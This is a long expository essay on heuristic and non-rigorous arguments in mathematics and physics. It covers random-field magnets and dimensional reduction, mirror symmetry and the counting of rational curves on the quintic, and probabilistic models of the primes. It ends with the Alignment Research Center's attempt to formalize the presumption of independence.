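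Jean Bricmont and Antti Kupiainen extended the result to low temperatures above zero by 1988, which ruled out what dimensional reduction had predicted for three dimensions. In 1990 Michael Aizenman and Jan Wehr proved that the two-dimensional magnet is disordered, as Imry and Ma had also predicted.

Ding and Zhuang (2021), in *Long range order for random field Ising and Potts models*, later gave a simpler proof of the three-dimensional results by extending a classic droplet-flipping argument for ordinary magnets. Ding, Liu and Xia (2022), in *Long range order for three-dimensional random field Ising model*, went further and showed that order survives at every temperature below the ordinary model's transition if the random field is weak enough. They also remark that mathematicians have settled physicists' debates about this model several times.

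### What went wrong

The weak point of the supersymmetry derivation is step 2, which is exact only if the equation for φ has a single solution for each random field. Imbrie says that Parisi and Sourlas had pointed this out themselves by 1982. The rigorous version did not help, because uniqueness fails for a magnet at low temperature.

A single variable with two preferred values shows the effect. Let φ satisfy φ³ − φ = h, with h = 0.1. This equation has three solutions, 1.047, −0.101 and −0.946, and the system settles at 1.047, where its energy is lowest. The formal calculation adds all three solutions, with a plus sign for each energy minimum and a minus sign for the maximum between them. The result is 1.047 + 0.101 − 0.946 = 0.202, far from the correct value of 1.047.

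The earlier derivation had a different gap. Agreement at every order of a series in g does not rule out an extra term such as e^(−1/g), whose series in g is zero at every order. This term grows from about 0.00005 at g = 0.1 to 0.37 at g = 1. Fisher and colleagues' physical explanation for the failure is that the formal method of averaging over the disorder neglects rare regions of the magnet that can matter a great deal.

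Dimensional reduction may still hold in some dimensions. Fytas, Martín-Mayor, Sourlas and colleagues (2016) tested it by simulation in *Restoration of dimensional reduction in the random-field Ising model at five dimensions*. They used five-dimensional grids up to 28 sites wide and found the lowest-energy arrangement for ten million sets of random fields at each grid size and field strength. They then compared the critical exponents with those of the ordinary model, including ν, which describes how fast the range of correlations grows near the transition, and η, which describes how correlations weaken with distance at the transition.

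| Dimensions of the random-field model | ν | η | ν, ordinary model in two fewer dimensions | η, ordinary model in two fewer dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.38 ± 0.10 | 0.515 ± 0.001 | no transition | no transition |
| 4 | 0.872 ± 0.006 | 0.193 ± 0.001 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.626 ± 0.015 | 0.055 ± 0.015 | 0.630 | 0.036 |

In five dimensions, the exponents match the predicted values to within their uncertainties, or fall slightly outside them. In four dimensions they clearly disagree, and ν differs from its predicted value by more than twenty times its uncertainty. Checking only whether the magnet orders would have missed the failure in four dimensions, because the droplet argument and dimensional reduction both imply that it orders there.

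Physicists still disagree about why and exactly where reduction breaks down. Calculations near six dimensions ignore certain terms that break the supersymmetry, because these terms fade at large distances. Kaviraj, Rychkov and Trevisani (2021), in *The Fate of Parisi-Sourlas Supersymmetry in Random Field Models*, argue that some of these terms stop fading in lower dimensions. Rychkov puts the change at about 4.5 dimensions. In 2022 his institute announced this work under the title *Slava Rychkov and his collaborators solved a 40-year-old problem*, with the caveat "If they are right" in the text.

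Tarjus, Tissier and Balog (2025), in *On the breakdown of dimensional reduction and supersymmetry in random-field models*, place the change at 5.11 ± 0.09 dimensions instead. They follow whole functions rather than a few coefficients, and they find that the supersymmetric description of the transition ceases to exist below that dimension. In the other account, the description still exists but becomes unstable, so a carefully tuned magnet might still follow it. Tarjus and colleagues find that avalanches, in which a tiny change in the field flips a large region at once, dominate the transition below 5.11 dimensions.

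The two accounts disagree about five dimensions. Reduction is exact there if the change comes at 4.5 and slightly wrong if it comes at 5.11. The simulations are not precise enough to decide between them, and Fytas and colleagues allow that the change might come slightly above five. When a referee asked Tarjus and colleagues in 2025 how the quantities in their calculation correspond to the kind of terms used in the other account, they replied that this "remains an open problem". *Activated dynamics in the quantum random field Ising model* (2026) adopts the figure of about 5.1.

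The same calculation has led physicists to different conclusions about where dimensional reduction fails. The dangerous terms form a family numbered by p, and in 6 − ε dimensions the correction that makes them dangerous grows like p²ε². Dmitry Feldman considered very large p at a fixed small ε and concluded that reduction fails everywhere below six dimensions. Kaviraj and colleagues kept p fixed and increased ε, and concluded that reduction breaks down only at some lower dimension. Both extend the formula beyond the range where anyone has shown it to be reliable, which is how the original prediction for three dimensions went wrong.

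### Branched polymers, where the same idea worked

In 1981 Parisi and Sourlas applied dimensional reduction to branched polymers, which are tree-shaped molecules whose units never overlap. The number of possible shapes with N units grows roughly like N^(−θ) × Aᴺ for some constant A. They predicted θ from an exponent in a simpler problem with two fewer dimensions.

Brydges and Imbrie (2003), in *Branched polymers and dimensional reduction*, note good reasons to doubt the prediction. Similar reasoning had failed for the random-field magnet, and here too the derivation discarded terms that break the supersymmetry. Brydges and Imbrie nevertheless proved an exact relation between branched polymers in D + 2 dimensions and a gas of hard spheres in D dimensions. The relation requires negative values of the parameter that controls the gas's density, which no real gas can have, though the formulas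 still make sense.

The simplest case is D = 0, where space is a single point with room for at most one particle. The sum over states of this gas is 1 + z, where z is the density parameter. Brydges and Imbrie's relation turns the logarithm of 1 + z into a count of flat polymers made of touching discs. The total volume of arrangements of N discs is then (2π)^(N−1)/N. For two discs this gives π, because the second disc can sit anywhere on a circle of length 2π around the first, and we halve the total because the discs are interchangeable. The factor 1/N means that θ = 1 in two dimensions. The case D = 1 gives θ = 3/2 in three dimensions, and both values match the 1981 prediction.

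The proof covers polymers in continuous space rather than on a grid, though physicists expect the exponents to be the same. Imbrie had helped to refute dimensional reduction for the magnet before he helped to prove it for polymers. In *Dimensional reduction for directed branched polymers*, Imbrie (2004) wrote that its failure for the magnet "underscores the importance of having an exact result".

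Kaviraj and Trevisani (2022) offered an explanation for the difference in *Random Field φ³ Model and Parisi-Sourlas Supersymmetry*, which applied to polymers the method that they and Rychkov had used for the magnet. The terms that break the supersymmetry in the magnet have counterparts in the polymer problem, but those counterparts seem to stay negligible in every dimension. By then the prediction was 41 years old, and mathematicians had known for almost two decades that it was right.

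## Counting curves with string theory

In 1991 four string theorists published answers to a curve-counting problem in pure geometry that mathematicians had solved only for curves of degree one and two. Their argument relied on an unproved equivalence between two very different spaces. Two mathematicians soon contradicted the answer for degree three with a computer calculation, but the mistake was in the mathematicians' program. By 1998 mathematicians had proofs that covered every degree.

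### The problem

Take five complex numbers x₁ to x₅, not all zero, and treat two such lists as the same point if one is a multiple of the other. These points form a four-dimensional projective space. A quintic threefold is the set of points that satisfy one polynomial equation whose terms all have degree five, such as

x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ + x₄⁵ + x₅⁵ = 0.

The equation reduces the dimension from four to three. A rational curve of degree k is one we can trace out by setting each coordinate equal to a polynomial of degree k in two parameters, u and v. Lines have degree one, conics two and twisted cubics three.

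A rough count, which is an exercise in *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024), suggests that a quintic threefold contains finitely many rational curves of each degree. Five polynomials of degree k describe a rational curve of degree k, and together they have 5k + 5 coefficients. Rescaling all the coordinates together or relabeling the points along the curve doesn't change the curve, which removes four degrees of freedom and leaves 5k + 1 unknowns. Substituting the polynomials into the quintic equation gives a polynomial of degree 5k, whose 5k + 1 coefficients must all be zero, so there are as many equations as unknowns.

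That does not guarantee a finite answer. The quintic above contains infinitely many lines, because the line (u, −u, av, bv, cv) satisfies the equation whenever a⁵ + b⁵ + c⁵ = 0. The problem therefore concerns a general quintic, whose coefficients have no special pattern. Herbert Clemens conjectured that a general quintic has finitely many smooth rational curves of each degree. By about 2000, mathematicians had proved this only for degrees below ten.

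Philip Candelas recalls in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute interview *Oxford University mathematicians Xenia de la Ossa and Philip Candelas in conversation* that Hermann Schubert found 2,875 lines and calculated the number twice, by different methods. Sheldon Katz found 609,250 conics in the 1980s. Direct calculation beyond conics looked very difficult.

### Two spaces with the same physics

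String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, and its equations require ten dimensions of space and time. Physicists suppose that the six unseen dimensions are curled up into a small space called a Calabi-Yau manifold. One example is a quintic threefold, whose three complex dimensions are equivalent to six ordinary ones.

Two different spaces can give strings exactly the same physics. The simplest case is a circle of radius R, which Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, uses to introduce the idea. A string's momentum around the circle comes in multiples of 1/R, and the string can also wind around the circle m times. In suitable units, its energy E satisfies

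E² = M² + (n/R)² + (mR)²,

where n counts the units of momentum and M covers everything else. Replacing R by 1/R and swapping n with m leaves the energy unchanged. With R = 2, n = 3 and m = 1, for example, the last two terms add up to 6.25, and they do so again with R = 1/2, n = 1 and m = 3. No measurement of energies could tell the large circle from the small one.

Mirror symmetry extends this to pairs of Calabi-Yau manifolds with different overall structures. One set of numbers describes a manifold's size and another describes its shape. The quintic has one size parameter and 101 shape parameters. In the late 1980s several physicists noticed that nothing in the physics determined which set was which, so they suggested that each manifold might have a partner with the two sets swapped. Candelas calls this reasoning "a weak argument".

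The known examples did not seem to support it at first. Physicists using one construction and geometers using another found manifolds mostly on opposite sides of the swap, and each group thought its own sample was typical. Candelas and his students Monika Lynker and Rolf Schimmrigk then used a broader construction to work through about 6,000 types, and a plot of their numbers was almost symmetric.

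Greene and Plesser (1991), in *Mirror Manifolds*, review these arguments and their own direct construction of mirror pairs. For the quintic, they start from the family

x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ + x₄⁵ + x₅⁵ = 5ψx₁x₂x₃x₄x₅,

which has 125 symmetries that multiply the coordinates by fifth roots of 1. They treat points related by these symmetries as a single point and then smooth out the places where this leaves the space singular. The result has 101 size parameters and one shape parameter, which depends on ψ. Greene and Plesser argued from physics that it was the quintic's mirror.

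### One series for every degree

Candelas, de la Ossa and colleagues (1991), in *A Pair of Calabi-Yau Manifolds as an Exactly Soluble Superconformal Theory*, used this pair to count curves. Their collaborators were Paul Green and Linda Parkes. They studied a quantity called a Yukawa coupling, which measures how strongly three particles interact, and computed it on the mirror, where the calculation is easier:

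1. On the quintic, the coupling starts at 5, a value from classical geometry. It then has corrections from strings that wrap around rational curves, which is possible because a rational curve over the complex numbers is a sphere. If nₖ is the number of rational curves of degree k, the coupling is 5 + n₁q + (8n₂ + n₁)q² + (27n₃ + n₁)q³ + …, where q shrinks as the quintic grows.
2. On the mirror, the matching coupling depends on shape and has no such corrections. Ordinary integrals called periods determine it. With z = 1/(5ψ)⁵, the main period is ω = 1 + 120z + 113,400z² + …, where the coefficient of zⁿ is (5n)!/(n!)⁵. The coupling is 5/((1 − 3125z)ω²).
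3. A second period gives the translation between the two spaces, q = z + 770z² + …. Changing variables from z to q multiplies the coupling by the cube of (q/z)(dz/dq).
4. Written in terms of q, the coupling is 5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …. Comparing this with step 1 gives every nₖ in turn.

The first count is easy to check by hand. At first order in q, the factor 1/(1 − 3125z) contributes 3,125, the factor 1/ω² contributes −240, and the change of variables contributes −2,310. These add up to 575, and multiplying by 5 gives 2,875. For degree two, subtracting 2,875 from 4,876,875 and dividing by 8 gives 609,250, which matches Katz's count. For degree three, subtracting 2,875 from 8,564,575,000 and dividing by 27 gives 317,206,375.

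Higher degrees need only more terms of the same series. Candelas and colleagues published the first ten values, of which these are a selection:

| Degree | Predicted number of rational curves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,875 |
| 2 | 609,250 |
| 3 | 317,206,375 |
| 4 | 242,467,530,000 |
| 5 | 229,305,888,887,625 |
| 10 | 704,288,164,978,454,686,113,488,249,750 |

A string can wrap the same curve several times, and these wrappings also contribute to the coupling. Candelas and colleagues guessed that each multiple wrapping contributes k³ times the appropriate power of q, and acknowledged that they had not done the computation. The guess matters as early as degree two, where ignoring double wrappings of lines would give 4,876,875/8, or 609,609.375, conics.

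They already knew the correct number of conics, so matching it was limited evidence for their guess. They relied more on divisibility. They had to divide by 27 to get n₃, by 64 to get n₄, and so on, and every answer was a whole number. If the remainders had been random, the chance of this at all nine degrees from two to ten would have been about 1 in 5 × 10¹⁹. The pattern clearly had a cause, but the whole numbers might not have been counts of curves. In *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, a guide for mathematicians, Morrison wrote that the arguments had "a rather numerological flavor". He also knew of no proof that the coefficients in step 4 would always be whole numbers, even before the division.

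The calculation had passed one check from within physics. At ψ = 0 the model becomes one that physicists could already solve exactly, and the calculated coupling there matched the known value.

### What mathematicians could not define

The integrals on the mirror were ordinary mathematics, but the claim that they gave the coupling on the quintic was difficult to justify. Physicists defined that coupling through a path integral, a sum over all possible motions of a string, and the path integral had no mathematical definition. Morrison lists three things that lacked a proper definition: the scale on which to measure the coupling, the size parameter on the quintic side, and the exact relation between the correction terms and the numbers of curves. The claim in step 4 therefore assumed that natural choices on the mirror corresponded to the right physical quantities on the quintic.

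Morrison also showed that mirror symmetry could not hold in its obvious general form, in which every Calabi-Yau manifold has a mirror. Some Calabi-Yau manifolds have no shape parameters, so their mirrors would have no size parameters, but every Calabi-Yau manifold has at least one size parameter. He replaced "every" with "most", which avoided the counterexample but made the conjecture even vaguer. Mathematicians could not yet try to prove the general conjecture, but they could test its prediction that a general quintic contains 317,206,375 twisted cubics.

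### The disagreement over cubics

Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, were already working on the number of cubics. They used standard algebraic geometry, but the calculation was long enough to need several computers. Candelas recalls that they got "a very different number".

According to Candelas, the algebraic geometers trusted Ellingsrud and Strømme because they understood the method in principle, even though the calculation was complicated. The physicists replied that anyone could read the quintic paper and see how the answer was obtained. Relations between the two fields were already awkward, and mathematicians were also arguing over Edward Witten's unproved results. Candelas remembers mathematicians closing their office doors so that nobody would see them talking to a physicist. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Explore Mirror Link Between Two Geometric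 Worlds* recounts that the two groups met in May 1991 at a hastily arranged conference in Berkeley.

Candelas says the dispute took a year to resolve. One of the mathematicians' original programs had an elementary error, and once it was corrected they also got 317,206,375. Clemens told de la Ossa and Candelas the news in an email that said "Physics wins." Morrison's guide, from early 1992, still has a sentence about difficulties with n₃, followed by the words "Not any more!!"

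The geometers had good reason to trust their method, but that did not justify trusting the program. The physicists' value for n₃ came from a formula that had already produced the right numbers of lines and conics and a long run of whole numbers, so an error in n₃ would have meant an error in that formula. Before anyone found the bug, an observer could reasonably have been undecided, because the disagreement showed only that at least one side had made a mistake.

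A corrected check can be less convincing when the people doing it know the expected answer, because they may stop looking for errors once they reach it. Here the two results agreed in all nine digits, which is very unlikely to happen through a series of convenient corrections. Ellingsrud and Strømme published their count in *The Number of Twisted Cubic Curves on the General Quintic Threefold* (1995). In *Bott's Formula and Enumerative Geometry* (1994), they also counted cubics and some degree-four curves on other spaces defined by general polynomial equations, and the results were again consistent with mirror symmetry.

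### A definition and two proofs

The agreement on cubics did not prove the formula for every degree. A proof first needed a precise definition of what the series counted, which the mathematician Maxim Kontsevich supplied in 1994. He counted maps from a sphere, or from several spheres joined together, into the quintic, rather than the curves themselves. A map can wrap a line twice, so the total need not be a whole number. For degree two it is 609,609.375, which includes 1/8 for the double wrappings of each of the 2,875 lines. The correction for double wrappings subtracts these contributions, leaving the 609,250 conics. Other mathematicians derived the general rule for multiple wrappings, confirming the one the physicists had guessed.

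Kontsevich's definition made the conjecture precise without requiring a proof of Clemens's conjecture. It uses what Lian and Liu, in *On the Mirror Conjecture*, call "virtual numbers" of curves, which are defined whether or not the actual curves are finite in number. Kontsevich also found a way to calculate these numbers by letting a group of rotations act on the surrounding projective space, which reduces the count to contributions from maps that the rotations leave fixed. In principle this method determines the answer in any degree, and he used it to check the physicists' numbers, but it did not show that the two sets of numbers agree in every degree.

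In March 1996 Alexander Givental posted a paper claiming a proof. He compared two series, one built from the periods on the mirror and the other from Kontsevich's maps, and argued that both obey a recursion with only one suitable solution. Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau published another proof in 1997. They also used rotations and fixed points, but replaced Givental's recursion with a relation they called Euler data.

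A bitter dispute arose over whether Givental's paper was complete. Lian and Liu, who are parties to the dispute, say that they spent months trying to reconstruct the argument, consulted other experts and asked Givental for details without success. They say that one step left out several special cases, so its proof was wrong, and that another consisted of a single sentence referring to a similar calculation in a 228-page paper. They also say that the only argument for the paper's main theorem was three short remarks near the end, which did not prove it.

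Givental gave his side in a 1998 footnote, which Lian and Liu quote to rebut it. He called the two proofs variants of the same proof and said Lian, Liu and Yau had borrowed a key idea from him. In his view, their paper merely confirmed that the work had been complete for two years. Lian and Liu deny the borrowing and trace the idea to earlier work that both sides knew.

Two 1998 papers went back over Givental's argument. One, by four Italian mathematicians, ran to more than 80 pages and filled some of the gaps. According to Lian and Liu, Rahul Pandharipande filled the rest in the other paper, with help from the 1997 proof. The length of these repairs suggests that the original was at least very hard to check, though it doesn't show how much of the proof Givental already had. Lian and Liu say that most people in the field now credit both papers. *Adventures in algebraic geometry* credits Givental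 alone with the 1996 proof.

Both sides agreed that the theorem was true but disagreed about whether a written argument counted as a proof. Experts could not settle that quickly, even with the text in front of them. The physicists' numbers, by contrast, had been testable since 1991.

Mathematicians confirmed the answer by a different method, as they did with Parisi's formula for spin glasses, and neither proof makes the path integral rigorous. The proofs also cover only particular kinds of spaces, while mirror symmetry is a much broader claim. About 400 million mirror pairs were known by 2018, according to Quanta Magazine, but no one had proved why they exist in general.

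In 1996, Andrew Strominger, Yau and Eric Zaslow proposed an explanation that extends the example of the circle. They suggested dividing a Calabi-Yau manifold into higher-dimensional versions of a doughnut's surface and replacing each radius by its reciprocal to build the mirror. But some of these pieces shrink to a point, and a radius of zero has no reciprocal. Kontsevich had proposed another general explanation in 1994, which treats the two geometries as different descriptions of one algebraic structure. *Adventures in algebraic geometry* calls it the most active area of the subject.

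### Does the success support string theory?

String theory has no experimental confirmation as a theory of gravity, so some of its supporters cite its record in mathematics as support. Rickles, a philosopher of science, defends this argument. He models it on the "no-miracles" argument of J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of theories about electrons would be a strange coincidence if electrons did not exist.

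Rickles applies the same reasoning to mathematical success. Physical principles led string theorists to a mathematical structure, which then produced surprising claims, such as the number of cubics. Nobody had used these claims to build the structure, and they turned out to be right. He concludes that this makes string theory more credible as physics. He thinks it helps make it rational to pursue string theory, and perhaps to fund it ahead of its rivals, but he does not say that it makes the theory true.

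The physicist Lee Smolin has a counterexample. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were knotted tubes in the ether, a substance then thought to fill space. This led Peter Guthrie Tait to classify the possible knots, which began knot theory. The mathematics flourished, but atoms are not knots. Rickles replies that knots later proved useful in several parts of physics, so Kelvin had found something of value. He also accepts that the success of knot theory should have counted in favour of Kelvin's atoms until better evidence appeared. His position is consistent, but it means that the same kind of evidence once supported a theory that was wrong about atoms.

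Another objection comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. When a physical theory fails an experiment, scientists don't conclude that its mathematics is false, so it seems wrong to count the theory's successes as evidence that the mathematics is true. Rickles answers that the same is true of a consistent physical theory, because it would be correct in a suitably arranged universe. That answer concedes a lot, since the question about string theory is whether it describes this universe.

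Rickles also reverses an argument by W. V. O. Quine, who held that experiments that confirm a physical theory confirm the mathematics it needs. Rickles sees no reason why support could not pass from mathematics to physics as well. But in this case the match by itself is not evidence that strings exist, because a general quintic would have the same number of cubics, and the series would give the same 317,206,375, whether or not nature contained strings. The match is evidence that the equations of string theory are consistent with each other and that mirror symmetry holds for this pair.

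A much simpler example has the same feature. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Mathematics* (Molinini, 2023) describes a water-filled tank whose base is a right-angled triangle with sides a, b and c, the longest being c. The tank can turn about a vertical rod at one of its sharp corners. Water pushes on each wall with a force proportional to the wall's length, and the turning effects are proportional to a²/2, b²/2 and c²/2. Conservation of energy means that the tank cannot start turning by itself, so the effects must balance and a² + b² = c². Molinini argues that some successes of physics in mathematics depend on conservation principles like this one. The derivation works even if the tank is imaginary, so the truth of Pythagoras's theorem is not evidence that such a tank exists.

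Candelas takes a stronger view than Rickles. He doubts that a theory as rich as string theory could have no application to the physical world. This would be a good argument if mathematically fertile theories usually turned out to be right about nature. Testing that would require a set of such theories that included the failures, such as Kelvin's theory of atoms, and Rickles does not assemble one.

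Nancy Cartwright and Roman Frigg object that string theory has advanced in explanation and unification but not in testable predictions, which they regard as the main reason to believe a theory is true. Rickles responds that they have moved from asking whether a theory is worth pursuing to asking whether it is true. De la Ossa similarly separates the two questions, saying people could throw string theory away as a physical theory and still use it as a source of new ideas in mathematics.

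## Treating the primes as random, and the attempt to give such arguments rules

Number theorists have long made heuristic arguments about the prime numbers by treating them as if they were picked at random. A student can learn this method in an afternoon and apply it to hundreds of questions, whereas replicas and mirror manifolds take years of specialist training to use. The method's long record shows where such arguments work and how they fail. It is also the main example behind an AI safety research programme that aims to give heuristic arguments rules precise enough for a computer to apply.

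### Cramér's model

Whether a number is prime is not a matter of chance, but the primes thin out in a regular way. By the prime number theorem, about one in log n numbers near n is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. In 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér proposed a model in which each number n from 3 upwards is "prime" with probability 1/log n, independently of every other number. If a statement is almost certain to hold for these random primes, that is some evidence that it holds for the real ones.

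Twin primes are pairs that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The model gives an estimate of how many there are:

1. The number n is "prime" with chance 1/log n, and n + 2 has almost the same chance.
2. The two events are independent in the model, so both happen with chance about 1/(log n)².
3. Adding up these chances for every n up to 100 million gives about 333,500 pairs.

The true count is 440,312, so the estimate is about a quarter too low. The error comes from step 2, because whether a small prime divides n affects whether it divides n + 2. If n is odd, so is n + 2, so both are odd half the time. If they were independent, both would be odd only a quarter of the time, so correcting for this doubles the estimate. For divisibility by 3, independence would give a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple. The actual chance is 1/3, because this happens only when n leaves remainder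 2 on division by 3, so the correction multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16, and larger primes contribute factors ever closer to 1.

Multiplying all these factors gives about 1.32, which raises the estimate to about 440,370, within 60 of the true count. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that no further correction matters as the numbers grow.

Proof is far behind, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and other mathematicians soon cut the figure to 246, where it stayed until 2026. *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, describes three improvements within a week. Julia Stadlmann of Oxford reached 240 on 31 August. On 3 September the company Axiom Math used its AI system to reach 212, and hours later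 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 had reached 186.

The uncorrected model also fails completely for pairs n and n + 1 that are both prime. It predicts about as many of these as prime pairs n and n + 2, and therefore infinitely many. The only one is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. Kannan Soundararajan raises this objection when he introduces the model in his lectures *The distribution of prime numbers*. The correction for small primes handles this case too, since the factor for the prime 2 is zero.

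### Maier's theorem

For almost fifty years, mathematicians could regard such corrections as details that would average out over a long enough stretch of numbers. The model predicts about (log x)² primes between x and x + (log x)³. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, that is about 53,000 primes among 12.2 million numbers, with a typical random variation of less than half a per cent. This percentage shrinks towards zero as x grows, so in the model the count in every such stretch gets proportionally closer to the expected number.

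In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the actual primes do not behave this way. Infinitely many of these stretches contain at least some fixed percentage more primes than expected, and infinitely many contain at least some fixed percentage fewer. The percentages depend on the power of log x, but the result holds for every power above 1.

William Banks, Kevin Ford and Terence Tao, in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019), trace the discrepancy to the same source as the error for twin primes. Cramér's random numbers fall on multiples of 2, 3 and 5 as often as on other numbers, but no prime above 5 is a multiple of any of these.

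A small example shows why this matters for stretches of numbers. The product of 2, 3, 5 and 7 is 210, so the pattern of their multiples repeats every 210 numbers. Each block of 210 has 48 numbers that none of the four divides, or 2.3 in every ten on average. These 48 are unevenly spaced. The nine numbers from 210k + 2 to 210k + 10 are all multiples of 2, 3, 5 or 7, so none is prime when k is at least 1. The next ten contain four possible primes, 210k + 11, 210k + 13, 210k + 17 and 210k + 19. In the long run the primes divide equally among the 48 positions, so these stretches of ten contain 75 per cent more primes than average. Maier used the product of many more small primes and showed that the unevenness never quite disappears, even over stretches as long as a power of log x.

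Andrew Granville repaired the model by first removing the multiples of small primes and then choosing at random among the remaining numbers, with a higher chance for each. This changes the predicted length of the longest gaps between primes. In Cramér's model, the chance that h numbers in a row near x are all composite is about e^(−h/log x). Since there are about x places where a run could start, the longest run should be about h = (log x)². Granville's version implies that some gaps eventually exceed this by about 12 per cent.

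Computation has not settled which figure is right. *Maximal gaps between prime k-tuples* (2013) examined the 75 record gaps among primes below 4 × 10¹⁸ and found none above (log x)². The longest gap, 1,476, is about 16 per cent below that value. Someone judging only by the data would prefer Cramér's figure, although his model is the one with the known flaw.

The model is still useful despite this flaw. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) notes that the model's prediction is correct for stretches somewhat longer than the square root of x if the Riemann hypothesis holds, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports a proof of that hypothesis. The model can also be accurate enough for computer science. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) uses a Cramér-style model to estimate how many primes short stretches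 can contain, which requires only a rough upper limit. Maier's percentages are tiny and leave that limit plausible, but the paper concedes that they should perhaps reduce the reader's confidence in the model.

### Cubes that never add up to a cube

The same kind of guess works for equations. Consider x³ + y³ = z³ in positive whole numbers, with y no larger than x:

1. For a given x there are x choices of y, and each sum x³ + y³ lies between x³ and 2x³.
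2. That range contains x³ numbers, of which about 0.26x are cubes.
3. If the sums land on cubes no more and no less often than random numbers would, each has a chance of about 0.26/x². The x sums together give about 0.26/x expected solutions.
4. Adding 0.26/x over all x gives a total that grows without limit, so the equation should have infinitely many solutions.

By Fermat's last theorem, there are no solutions, but the data gave only weak evidence against the heuristic argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which works through this example, puts the expected number of solutions with x and y up to a million at about three. On that estimate, the chance of finding none would be about 5 per cent, which is low but not conclusive.

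Step 4 fails because the chances for different x are linked. Besides multiplying a solution's numbers by a constant, mathematicians can use a formula to turn any solution into another whose numbers have about nine times as many digits. They also proved that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the endless series of extra chances in step 4 does not exist.

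Nothing in the calculation distinguishes this equation from one where the guess works. In 1769 Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The same reasoning predicts that Euler was wrong, and it predicts solutions about as sparse as those it wrongly predicts for cubes, a roughly constant number each time the size of the numbers doubles. In 1988 Noam Elkies found that solutions do exist. The smallest is

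95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Each of these calculations failed because it multiplied the chances of events as if they were independent, when an exact rule connects them. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, the multiples of small primes repeat in a fixed pattern, and one solution in cubes generates others. Some of these rules are much harder to notice than others. Anyone can see the rule about even numbers, but it took 49 years for someone to show how the pattern of small primes affects Cramér's model.

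The calculated probability does not reveal the problem. It was 100 per cent both for infinitely many neighbouring primes and for a solution in cubes. This figure accounts only for the chance that the random draws come out unusually, and leaves out the possibility that the events are connected in a way nobody has noticed.

### The presumption of independence

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu wrote *Formalizing the presumption of independence* at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They name and define the step these arguments share. The presumption of independence is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y when nothing is known about how the quantities X and Y are related. Anyone who later finds a relation between them can overturn the estimate.

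The step is useful well beyond the primes. SHA-256, for example, is a standard procedure that scrambles data into 256 bits. Nobody could try every 256-bit input to see whether any produces all zeros, but treating the output bits as independent coin tosses gives an estimate. Each input then has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, and there are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent.

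Christiano and colleagues also sampled problems from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved questions in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three-quarters of the conjectures, and that Cramér's model alone would support about 30 per cent. They warn against taking these figures too seriously. Without fixed rules, a person might find equally convincing arguments for false conclusions.

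Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), notes that there had been few earlier attempts to write down such rules. Tao had stated the principle in 2012 as advice to mathematicians: treat events as independent unless there is an obvious reason to expect a strong correlation. Applying this advice still requires a person to decide what counts as obvious.

### What a heuristic estimator would do

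A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Christiano and colleagues seek a counterpart that they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments, and always return a number, its best estimate of Y given those arguments. With no arguments, it would return a default estimate. Like a proof checker, it would evaluate the arguments it is given and would not have to find them.

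As a small example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and √103. Each argument is a calculation of one digit. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5.

| Digits calculated so far | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 13.5 |
| √101 gives 5 | 5 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 14 |
| √102 gives 4 | 5 + 4 + 4.5 = 13.5 |
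| √103 gives 1 | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 |

Christiano and colleagues require estimates to be linear, so the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate. They also require estimates to respect proofs. Given a proof that Y is at least zero, the estimate of Y must stay at zero or above, whatever other arguments are considered.

In a later paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, which the Alignment Research Center announced in 2024, researchers added the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Suppose that the estimator has no digits yet and must estimate what its own output will be once it has the first one. That output will be the digit plus 9. Over the ten possible digits it averages 13.5, which equals the present estimate. If it averaged 14, the estimator should return 14 already. In symbols,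 if G(Y | Π) is the estimate given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is some of those arguments, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The table also shows that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. The true sum is 10, but correctly calculating the first digit moved the estimate from 13.5 to 14. A proof can't mislead in this way or need revising later, because it rules out every way its conclusion could be false, whereas a heuristic estimate relies on the assumption that there are no connections beyond those already mentioned.

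Revisions to these estimates are often small. Applied to x⁴ + y⁴ = z⁴, the argument gives a 2.8 per cent chance of a solution. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3 per cent, and allowing for multiples of smaller solutions lowers it to 1.4 per cent. Allowing for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7 per cent, and allowing for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent. The revision was much larger for cubes, where a single discovery lowered the estimate from 100 per cent to zero.

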